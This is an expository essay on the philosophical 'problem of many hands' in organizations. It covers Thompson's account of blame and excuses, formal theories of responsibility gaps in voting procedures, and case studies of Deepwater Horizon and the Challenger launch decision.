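# The problem of many hands inside engineering organizations

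## What the problem of many hands is

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people in an organization contributed. It arises in large organizations of all kinds, including ministries, banks and aircraft manufacturers. After a disaster, investigators can usually list dozens of people who designed, approved, tested or supervised some part of what failed. Most of them did only a little, few intended harm, and nearly all can point to someone else whose decision seems to have mattered more. Standard examples are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

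The name comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It alludes to "dirty hands", an older puzzle about whether politicians must sometimes do wrong to govern well. Philosophers who wrote about that puzzle tended to picture a solitary official who gathers the facts, agonizes and then acts. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the paper, objected that so many officials contribute to modern government in so many ways that it is difficult "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. Lost emails and faulty memories make the problem worse, but even a complete record of every meeting might not single anyone out.

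### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

One common response is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the 1980 paper, associates this view with the sociologist Max Weber and records two objections to it. Formal lines of authority are a poor guide to how decisions get made, and superiors control the people below them only imperfectly. Thompson also distrusted how easily leaders say "I accept full responsibility". The leader looks courageous, the public feels reassured that someone is in charge, and the inquiry into who did what tends to stop there. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, added that political leaders who perform this ritual typically suffer few consequences.

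The other common response is to blame the organization as a whole, or everyone in it equally. Either way, someone who fought a bad policy for months ends up in the same position as the person who pushed it through. Thompson objected to holding *only* the organization responsible, because individual members still bear many of the consequences and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. Penalties that fall without regard to what people did also give them little reason to behave better. He had no objection to fining companies or condemning their conduct, and thought it made little practical difference whether philosophers count a company as a moral agent.

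Thompson instead proposed going back to individuals and applying the ordinary conditions for blame more carefully. He thought this would let investigators assign blame in more cases than most people assume, though not in every case.

### Blame, tasks and legal liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about disasters often switch between them. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, or obliged to answer, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of making sure that something does or does not happen. An engineer who takes a job checking the welds on pressure vessels has forward-looking responsibility for those welds from her first day. If a vessel bursts, she is not necessarily to blame, since she may have checked every weld properly and the steel may have been bad.

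Legal liability differs from both. A court can order a company to pay damages even if none of its directors did anything wrong. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may have to answer for a harm they did not directly cause, because they have the money to pay or hold a certain office. Moral responsibility, unlike damages, does not have to be divided into shares that add up to a total. Thompson held that we can call one official more responsible than another without implying that each owes a matching share of the compensation.

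### The conditions for blame

Thompson's criteria for blame amount to causal contribution, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives nearly the same list and presents it as common ground among philosophers who disagree about much else.

The test for causal contribution is whether the outcome would have happened but for what a person did or failed to do. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book, Dobel (1988) quoted Thompson's description of this test as "deliberately weak". A great many people pass it, including whoever hired the careless welder. Passing only makes a person one causal factor among many. To pick out someone as *the* cause, or a major one, we have to ask what we were entitled to expect of a person in that position. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*,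 gave the example of an oil company executive who contributed less to an accident than the crew on the rig did. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still fairly cite them among the most important causes.

The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. Thompson treated both as aspects of acting voluntarily. Unlike the causal test, these conditions can be met to different degrees, so officials with more power to act, or better access to information, carry more responsibility than colleagues with less.

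Some engineering ethicists list wrongdoing as a further condition. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination from genetically modified crops, includes it, citing work by Neelke Doorn and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist. According to *The Food Warden*, a study of safety in synthetic biology that draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, a person may do wrong either by breaking a duty or by failing to live up to a forward-looking responsibility. The second kind of wrongdoing links the two directions of responsibility, so if a company never gives anyone the task of watching a particular hazard, blame is harder to place afterwards because nobody had that task to neglect.

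### The standard excuses

Officials who want to escape blame usually deny one of these conditions. Thompson took their excuses seriously and asked when each one holds.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is a denial of causal contribution. In organizations it is often true, since one employee can usually stand in for another. Suppose any of three managers could approve a risky component, and each would. Ana approves it, then says her decision made no difference because Ben would have approved it otherwise. This excuse shifts responsibility to Ben, but if he had approved the component, he could have said the same about Carla, and Carla could have said it about Ana. If the excuse clears Ana, it also clears the others, leaving nobody to answer for a decision that any of the three could have stopped by persuading the other two.

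To avoid this result, Thompson borrowed a modified causal test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. We set aside the other actions that would have been enough to produce the outcome, then ask whether this person's action would have been necessary. Without Ben and Carla, the component goes through only if Ana approves it, so she counts as a cause. This is a little awkward, because her refusal alone would have changed nothing. Thompson accepted the modification because otherwise, in cases with many hands, everyone might escape responsibility.

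"Someone else would have done worse" is a different plea. Wikisum gives Thompson's example of Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from somebody who would do more harm. A person who makes this plea admits contributing to the outcome but argues that the contribution was justified. The same notes cover "it's not my job", which can hold for someone whose office is remote from the decision but is weaker for an adviser who had a lot of influence over the final decision without making it.

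The excuse "I did not know" fails when the ignorance was deliberate, as when executives arrange not to hear things they might later have to deny hearing. It also fails when the ignorance was negligent, and Thompson's standard here is fairly demanding. Executives can be responsible even if they did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular check, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. Where a company rewards people for finishing fast, any competent manager should expect some of them to neglect safety. The excuse holds for someone who looked where a competent person would look and found nothing, although the General Motors ignition switch case shows that it can be hard to say how much looking is enough.

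"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Thompson compared the official to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, even though the storm has limited his options. Judging an official therefore requires asking which alternatives were realistically available. Having few options lessens the blame without removing it, and sometimes the person who pleads a lack of options helped to cause it. Dobel recounts Thompson's treatment of Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Thompson did not blame Beame for the emergency measures he had to take as mayor. But Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and its controller, and he bore a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that brought on the crisis. Assigning blame only by the current chain of command would miss the responsibility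 he carried over from those earlier jobs.

The credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007 offered both of these last excuses. They gave top ratings to securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. Their executives could say that they did not see the risk, and that the banks which paid them would have taken their business elsewhere. The pressure was real, because rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Thompson still rejected both excuses. Some of the agencies' own analysts knew what the securities were worth, and the agencies could have lowered the ratings sooner, since they eventually did lower them, with worse consequences for everyone.

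### Deepwater Horizon and the narrow description

In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. If we ask who is responsible for the environmental harm from the spill, we may find that no individual caused it in any strict sense. Thompson advised describing the outcome more narrowly and asking again.

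The presidential commission that investigated the blowout makes this possible, because it traced the immediate causes to a series of identifiable mistakes at three companies: BP, its cementing contractor Halliburton, and the rig's operator Transocean. In Thompson's summary of the findings, engineers obtained their managers' approval for riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards required. Halliburton cemented the well by a procedure with known flaws. Supervisors ignored early warnings that the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency, might fail. Transocean skipped a certification procedure that might have caught the problem. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. (The plan for responding to a spill, meanwhile, included measures to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.)

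Each item on this list is small enough for one person to be responsible for it. Somebody decided to go without the certification, and it makes sense to ask that person what they knew and what else they could have done, whereas nobody can answer for five million barrels of oil. A narrow description also rules out the excuse that the disaster would have happened anyway, because a person who skipped a check is responsible for skipping it even if the well would still have blown out.

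Thompson admitted the method's main limit, which is that the blame individuals deserve for their particular mistakes adds up to less than the harm. Philosophers dispute whether that shortfall is a real gap in responsibility or just what we should expect when small faults have large effects. A more practical limit is that the commission did not try to assign specific blame, and Thompson's own account identifies companies and positions, not people. He shows that someone could be held accountable for the skipped certification, but not that anyone was.

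### Design responsibility and its overseers

Thompson's later papers put more weight on responsibility for the structure of the organization itself, which he called design responsibility. Many disasters stem from how an organization divides its work, and people who have the knowledge and power to fix a bad structure are at fault if they leave it alone. But many people shape a structure, too. Some have retired. Others saw the defect but lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power did not know about it, though often they should have. Searching for past designers, like searching for past culprits, therefore tends not to identify any one person who is clearly responsible.

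The remedy is therefore to assign responsibility for the future. After a failure, investigators work out which faults were individual and which were structural. The organization then names particular people to monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whose job this is before the structure can fail again.

This still requires finding out who did what, even if nobody wants to punish them. Thompson criticized the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 for not doing this. The commission blamed a general "failure of imagination" and wrote of information that "was not shared", without saying who had failed to share it. A reader could not tell from this which offices to redesign.

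Overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable. Thompson matched these requirements to the conditions for individual blame, since an overseer who meets them acts neither under pressure nor in ignorance. But the requirements conflict. The most useful knowledge of an organization, such as which shortcuts are becoming habits, comes largely from years spent inside it and from friends who still work there, and those friendships make an overseer less independent. The agency that regulated offshore drilling had a crude version of this problem, because it also had to promote the industry and some of its officials hoped for jobs with the companies. The government later split the agency into three, but as Thompson noted, the best experts on drilling still came from the same backgrounds as the people they regulated and moved in the same circles.

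Thompson's answer was to add another body with a different outlook. The commission on the spill had proposed a citizens' advisory council, like one set up in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. Thompson described a version with 10 to 20 members, including ordinary residents of the affected area. Officials would attend but not vote.

Thompson conceded the irony of treating a problem of too many hands by adding more. He argued that the new overseers would have no other job and no interest that conflicts with oversight. That is a fair reply for oversight bodies that work side by side, though they may need rules about whose view prevails. It is less convincing when one body supervises another, because someone then has to oversee the supervisors, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

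Thompson thought that careful design could avoid this regress. His example was a proposed independent board that would choose which agency rates each new bond, so that banks could no longer shop around for a favourable rating. The US Senate adopted the proposal, but Congress then dropped it. The board would not check the ratings, so it would not duplicate the agencies' work. But the design deals less well with the regress, because in Thompson's description the Securities and Exchange Commission would appoint and oversee the board, which leaves open who would oversee the commission.

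There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Congress rejected both the ratings board and a requirement for citizens' councils in other regions. Some new offices were created after the failures Thompson examined, but one of them, a director of national intelligence personally responsible for coordinating the agencies, never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed. A person who is named as responsible but lacks the power to act can argue, with some justification, that they do not meet the control condition.

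### From government to engineering and computing

The idea spread well beyond political theory. In a 1996 paper on computing, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made it the first of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues describe the levels at which she found the problem. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate groups write its modules, often relying on code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, and when it controls a machine, it can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

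The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes, any one of which might not have been fatal without the others. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning adds to the problem because developers now build on models trained by other companies, which are also the work of many people. They still see tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

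Much of the work on the problem in engineering ethics has come from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where van de Poel, Doorn, Sjoerd Zwart and others took it up in the 2000s. They studied research and development networks, in which people from several organizations work on a technology together and no single manager oversees everyone. They focus largely on forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who in such a project should take responsibility for which risks while the design can still change.

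## Whether a gap remains after each person is judged

Investigators might follow Thompson's advice to judge people one at a time and clear everyone, even though someone still seems responsible for the harm. An open course at Delft University of Technology uses an invented case about firefighters' suits to introduce engineering students to this possibility.

A researcher studies the atomic properties of a promising fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who makes new suits from it. A fourth person at the brigade has the job of cleaning the suits. The material turns out to become carcinogenic when it touches washing powder, and a cleaner develops cancer and dies. (It is not quite clear whether the dead cleaner is the fourth person or a colleague.)

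All four pass the weak causal test, since the death depended on the research, the hiring, the design and the washing. All four also had some control. The designer could have picked an older fabric, for instance, and the director could have kept the old suits. So the judgment of each person depends almost entirely on what that person knew or should have known.

The researcher was studying atoms and had no obvious reason to think about laundry. The director reasonably relied on a designer. The fourth person washed dirty clothes with ordinary washing powder. The designer is harder to excuse, because anyone who designs clothing knows that people will wash it. If a routine test with detergent would have revealed the danger, the designer was negligent, so one person is responsible. The course's verdict that no individual is responsible therefore depends on the further assumption that no test we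 could reasonably expect of the designer would have revealed the danger.

But the puzzle also disappears if we push that assumption too far. If the four could not have found out even by pooling everything they knew, the death looks like an accident, and it is hard to see why the group should be to blame either. Some risks of new technologies may be impossible to discover before they occur, and van de Poel and Sand ask how far anyone, individually or collectively, can be responsible for those.

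The intermediate case is the troubling one. Suppose the researcher knew that alkaline substances break the material down into something harmful, and the fourth person knew that the brigade's powder was alkaline. Neither fact was alarming by itself, and nobody had the task of putting them together. It seems fair to say that the group should have found out, but not that any particular member should have.

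### The definition and why it matters

According to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a situation in which we can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible for it. This is narrower than Thompson's problem, which investigators can sometimes overcome. The narrower situation is commonly called a responsibility gap, though some philosophers call it a void.

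The suits case may not meet the first half of the definition. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish organized groups and people engaged in joint action from "occasional collections", whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organize themselves to prevent harm or do good. A researcher in a laboratory and a cleaner at a fire station are at best an occasional collection. They are responsible as a group only if it was reasonable to expect them, or someone on their behalf, to get in touch.

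Van de Poel and colleagues are mainly concerned with the practical problem that, after a wrongful harm, only the collective as a whole is left to answer for it. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) collect several reasons to care about such a gap. They quote Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who observed that victims have nobody to seek compensation or retribution from, and that the result of many deliberate decisions comes to resemble an act of God. They also quote the philosopher Philip Pettit, who warned that gaps invite abuse.

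Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five senses of responsibility, of which blame is only one, and describe a version of the problem for each. In the forward-looking version, the group ought to check the fabric, but no member has a duty to do it. That gap exists before anyone falls ill, so someone can still close it in time.

### Three votes for a release

Whether a gap remains can also depend on which test of causation is used. Suppose Dana, Eli and Femke vote 3 to 0 to release a product, which then injures someone. All three had seen the same worrying test results, so none of them can plead ignorance.

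Dana, Eli and Femke all voted for the release. Under majority rule, it would still have passed 2 to 1 if any one of them had voted no, whereas a rule requiring unanimity would have let any of them stop it alone. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, then nobody is responsible under majority rule and all three are under unanimity, even though they knew the same things and cast the same votes. On that view, a company could clear all its reviewers by switching from unanimity to majority rule.

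*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) uses a more exact version of the test that Thompson borrowed from Hart and Honoré. In this version, a person's act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was sufficient for the outcome. Under majority rule, Dana's and Eli's votes are together sufficient for the release. Eli's vote alone is not enough, so Dana's vote is a cause. The same reasoning works for every pair, so all three votes are causes. Under unanimity, the only sufficient set contains all three votes, and each is necessary to it.

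| Rule | Could have prevented it alone | Necessary part of a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Nobody | All three |
| Unanimity | All three | All three |

The second test also gives the more natural answer when the outcome is good. Braham and van Hees imagine three walkers who lift a fallen tree off a jogger when two would have been enough. It would be odd to say that none of the walkers helped.

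For a person who was a cause of an outcome to be responsible for it, Braham and van Hees also require that the person chose autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They judge this opportunity by comparing the "avoidance potential" of the person's options, which is roughly the number of realistic situations in which an option would *not* make that person a cause of the outcome. The person need not have been able to prevent the outcome. A vote against the release can never help to bring it about, so each reviewer had a better option than the one they took, and all three are responsible. For the same reason, a sniper who fires at a victim cannot excuse himself on the grounds that a second sniper was certain to fire as well.

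If Femke had voted no and lost 2 to 1, she would normally not be responsible under this account. Braham and van Hees add that the answer depends on how far back the analysis starts. If the committee could not have met without her and she agreed to join it, she may still share responsibility. Their account also does not determine how much responsibility each person bears, so it closes this gap without settling whom a company should discipline most.

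### Pettit's committee

Pettit thinks some gaps remain even when everyone votes. In his example, three workers decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. They vote separately on whether there is a serious danger, whether the device would work, and whether the loss of pay is bearable. They will buy the device if a majority says yes to each question.

The first worker votes no only on the pay, the second only on the device, and the third only on the danger. Every question passes 2 to 1, so the workers buy a device that all three oppose. If the spouses of the poorer workers complain, each worker can truthfully reply that they opposed it. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group.

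Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted no on all three questions and so avoided any part in the purchase. All three are responsible if we may reasonably ask people to do that, but if voting against one's honest judgment is wrong, the gap Pettit describes exists. Pettit did not settle which is true, and Braham and van Hees concede that strategic voting is less acceptable on questions of fact, especially among experts.

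This is a large concession for engineering. A reviewer asked whether a seal meets its specification should answer truthfully, even if she wants to stop the release for another reason. Pettit's gap therefore seems a real danger wherever a technical review breaks a decision into separate findings. An easy remedy is to ask the reviewers at the end whether they support the release as a whole.

Duijf and Van De Putte asked whether permitting untruthful votes would remove such gaps in general. They studied procedures in which at least three people vote on a list of criteria, no criterion needs unanimity, and the group's answers fix the decision. They proved that if untruthful voting is permitted, there are no gaps in Pettit's procedure or in any procedure where a yes on a given criterion always pushes the decision the same way. Some other procedures still have gaps.

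Suppose a release goes ahead if both halves of a system use a new data format, or if neither does. A reviewer who wants to stop it might answer "no" about the first half. That helps her if her colleagues think the second half has changed, but if they think it hasn't, her "no" helps the release go ahead. No vote she can cast guarantees that she won't contribute to the release.

### Voids, fragmentation and dictators

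Braham and van Hees proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* that no procedure can avoid the problem altogether, at least if we also want everyone who is responsible to be responsible for the same things.

They call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly among three candidates: Ben and Alice, who both work on voting theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

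The theorem is that any procedure with no voids and no fragmentation has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. In rough outline, suppose three managers push as hard as they can for different options (ship, delay and cancel), and the result is a delay. The manager who wanted to ship did all she could to avoid *not shipping*, so she is not responsible for that feature of the result. Likewise, the manager who wanted to cancel is not responsible for *not cancelling*. If there is no fragmentation, neither of them can be responsible for any feature of the result, and if there are no voids, the manager who wanted the delay must be responsible for all of it. Braham and van Hees then show that whoever wins such contests could have forced the result alone and must be able to force every other option too.

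The theorem assumes at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a plain vote to release or not. It also assumes that only individuals bear responsibility, and that they understand the procedure and have reasonable alternatives. Almost any feature of an outcome, however trivial, is assumed to be something a person might be responsible for, although the proof does not use all of these features. A more technical assumption is that the best way to promote a feature is always the best way to avoid its opposite. The theorem shows only that a procedure without a dictator can produce a void or fragmentation, so such a procedure may still work well most of the time.

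Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation over dictators, which are undesirable and often impractical, and over voids, which would let culpable managers escape blame. They worry that fragmentation makes blame less transparent, because people can argue endlessly about whose feature of the outcome was worse. This may matter less in engineering. Thompson's narrow descriptions of the Deepwater Horizon disaster already have the advantage of giving different people different things to answer for.

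### Deciding in turn

Engineering approvals usually pass from one person to the next, so the order of decisions might matter as well. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study this in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, using a strict version of the "could have prevented it" test. A person is responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. After a bad outcome, there is a gap if nobody meets this test and diffusion if more than one person does. If two factories pollute a river and kill fish that would have survived pollution from either one alone, each factory could have saved the fish, so responsibility is diffuse.

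Having people choose in turn sometimes closes the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a dance team will be disqualified unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose from the same three colours without talking, and all pick differently. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible and there is a gap. If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, each man can copy Ann, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann goes last, she can match either man, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. In a different example, no order closes the gap. A prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can no longer save him, and the board could never have guaranteed his survival.

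The same is true of the three reviewers under majority rule. After Dana votes yes, Eli cannot guarantee a rejection, because Femke might still vote yes. Once Eli has also voted yes, Femke can no longer prevent approval.

Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking a procedure for these defects is hard. When a logical formula describes the procedure, deciding whether it is free of diffusion is "Π₂-complete" and deciding whether it is free of gaps is "Π₃-complete". No fast general method exists for either unless P equals NP. Deciding whether a procedure is free of both defects is only Π₂-complete, so it is no harder than checking for diffusion alone. The difficulty matters more for large automated systems than for a board of three, where anyone can check the eight possible votes by hand.

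Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, asked which procedures avoid diffusion when people act in turn and know what has happened so far. With two people, one must be a dictator, and with more, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier steps always lead to one person who can choose any outcome alone. A review process that ends with one official free to ship or hold the product would fit this description.

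They note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but their theorem doesn't cover it because people vote at the same time. By their strict test, it avoids diffusion among three or more voters only because no single voter can ever guarantee the result, which leaves no one to blame. I would be wary of any design that passes this test until I had checked whether it leaves gaps in responsibility.

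### Davis and the henhouse

Most of this formal work assumes that people understand the situation they are in, so it helps little with the case of the firefighters' suits, where the difficulty is ignorance. The philosopher Michael Davis (2010) challenges ignorance as an excuse in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*. The title comes from an old joke in which a farmer calls out "Who's in there?" and a hobo stealing eggs answers, "Ain't no one here but us chickens!" Davis thinks engineers who plead "many hands" are doing much the same.

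He mainly argues that people can *take* responsibility, while the plea treats it only as something outsiders assign after studying the facts. An outsider may not know how a committee voted, but its members know what they did. They can also accept responsibility without knowing exactly how they contributed, as President Truman did with "The buck stops here".

Davis reads Thompson's problem as a lack of information, which more evidence might clear up. Missing information cannot be the whole problem, because in the 3 to 0 vote we know everything and the two tests still disagree. But Davis also argues that people can have duties without being at fault, and this does not depend on his reading of Thompson. A careful driver who hits a cat that darts into the road is not at fault, he argues, yet should still stop and see what can be done. Similarly, after the Therac-25 overdoses, the manufacturer's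 engineers had a duty to investigate and report before anyone knew who was to blame. Even if ignorance excuses engineers from blame, they still have to explain what happened and work out how to prevent it next time.

Applied to the suits, this means that the designer should have tried to find out, before the death, how the brigade would wash them. Afterwards she should trace the cause, publish it and warn other brigades, even if she had taken every reasonable precaution. "Many hands" is a poor excuse for skipping any of that. It may still explain why no one deserves blame for the death, and Davis does not show otherwise. He says that blame is the kind of responsibility that engineers, as engineers, care about least, but the cleaner's family may care about it more.

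Davis's argument also works better for some of the four than for others. He thinks engineers have accepted these duties as a profession, and he cites their codes of ethics as evidence, including one that requires them to acknowledge their errors. The director and the fourth person have made no such promise, and a clothing designer may not have either. If people become responsible by accepting responsibility, an organization still needs some arrangement for the jobs that nobody accepts.

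Ignorance is also only a temporary excuse. Davis observes that engineers tolerate a first mistake by someone who took reasonable care, but not a repetition of it. Anyone at the brigade who learns what caused the cleaner's death and lets the washing continue is much easier to hold responsible.

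## The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Several of the people who approved the launch could not easily claim ignorance, because they had spent about two hours on the telephone the evening before with engineers who thought it would be too cold to launch. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It questioned the main participants in the call, so the evidence about who did what is unusually good, although they disagreed about some of it and apparently nobody recorded the call.

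### The seal and the forecast

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rings of rubber-like material, the O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside forced the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, and the inner ring had to move across its groove and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If it moved too slowly, hot gas got past it, which engineers called "blow-by". Only the outer ring then kept the gas in, and it might not seal either once the metal had moved far enough.

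Cold makes the rings stiffer and slower. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared the effect to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. The worst blow-by he had seen in one of these joints happened on a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius) by Thiokol's calculation.

On 27 January 1986 NASA called off the launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast for that time was 26 degrees Fahrenheit (about -3 Celsius). Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, met with the engineers, then telephoned Allan McDonald, the director of the booster motor project, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum temperature. McDonald testified at the commission's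 hearing of 25 February that he also told Ebeling this should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision.

### The teleconference

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Florida time. It connected Thiokol's plant in Utah, Kennedy Space Center, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters. The commission listed 34 participants.

Thiokol's engineers presented a set of charts, some handwritten. Boisjoly described how hot gas had blackened the grease between the rings on the January 1985 flight. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75 degrees, and Boisjoly replied that there had been much less of it. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53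 degrees, the coldest they had been on any flight.

The NASA officials disliked Thiokol's proposed 53-degree limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that Thiokol's data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting earlier flights. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He did not deny asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, though he believed that only the people with him in the room at Kennedy had heard it. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, said he had understood the boosters to be qualified from 40 to 90 degrees. That range was a reason to doubt Thiokol's limit, but it was at least as strong a reason not to launch at 26 degrees. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not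 launch over Thiokol's objection.

Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not go against his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point. Mason, Kilminster and a third vice president, Calvin Wiggins, were ready to approve the launch, but Lund hesitated. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his vote.

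At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Thiokol's managers now reasoned that the inner ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the outer ring would seal if the inner one did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and sent it by fax.

McDonald, who had missed the private discussion because he was at Kennedy, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the booster's qualified limits. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the program manager above them, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in high seas, but they did not mention the O-rings.

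### Who knew and who could have stopped it

| Who | Knowledge before the launch | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson, Ebeling and other Thiokol engineers | The case against launching, and that their managers had overruled it | None formally, but they could have objected when the call resumed |
| McDonald (Thiokol, at Kennedy) | The case against launching, but not what happened in the private discussion | Little, since his superior Kilminster signed for the company |
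| Mason, Wiggins, Kilminster and Lund (Thiokol executives) | Everything in the first two rows, apart from McDonald's later arguments at Kennedy | Yes, since Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection |
| Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy (Marshall) | The engineers' advice and its reversal, but not the private discussion | They could have withheld their support or alerted Aldrich |
| William Lucas (director of Marshall) | That Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it | Outside the chain of decision, but he could have objected |
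| Aldrich, Jesse Moore (head of space flight) and Gene Thomas (launch director) | Nothing about Thiokol's objection | Yes |

The Rogers Commission concentrated on the last row. It found that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53 degrees. Officials have an obvious reason to say this after a disaster, but he and his colleagues never had the chance to decide with all the facts.

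Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich because the matter belonged at his own level and Thiokol had resolved it. No launch rule had been broken, so nothing obliged him to report it. This is a fairly weak version of "it's not my job". At the commission's hearing of 14 February, Aldrich recalled that managers at a meeting on the afternoon before the launch, which Mulloy attended, had asked everyone to review the temperatures and call if complications arose. Reinartz had even less of an excuse, because his deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him after a shorter call at 5:45 p.m. to alert Aldrich to a possible delay. When a commissioner asked whether he was the person who decided not to take the matter higher, Reinartz answered, "That is correct, sir."

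That exchange ties a particular omission to a particular person, which is what Dennis Thompson wanted from an inquiry. The third and fourth rows of the table contain seven such people. Each had heard the engineers' case and could have stopped the launch or passed the case to someone who probably would have stopped it. Challenger is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap in the strict sense, even though 34 people took part in the call.

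Those seven relied on one another's judgment. Hardy relied on Thiokol to say no if the danger was serious. When Lund heard Hardy's and Mulloy's reaction, he wondered what he had missed. Each organization treated the other's confidence as evidence, although neither had new data from flights or tests in the cold.

Some of the dissent also changed meaning as it was passed along. Just before the private discussion, McDonald remarked that the preflight leak test pushes the outer ring into the right position and the inner ring into the wrong one. He meant that the engineers should consider both effects, but Hardy took it as an argument for launching. When Lucas asked about the matter at five in the morning, he learned only that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that everyone now agreed.

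### Having to prove that it would fail

Before other flights, Thiokol had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that before this one, his people were looking for a way to prove that the boosters would not work. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. He realized only several days later that the roles had switched.

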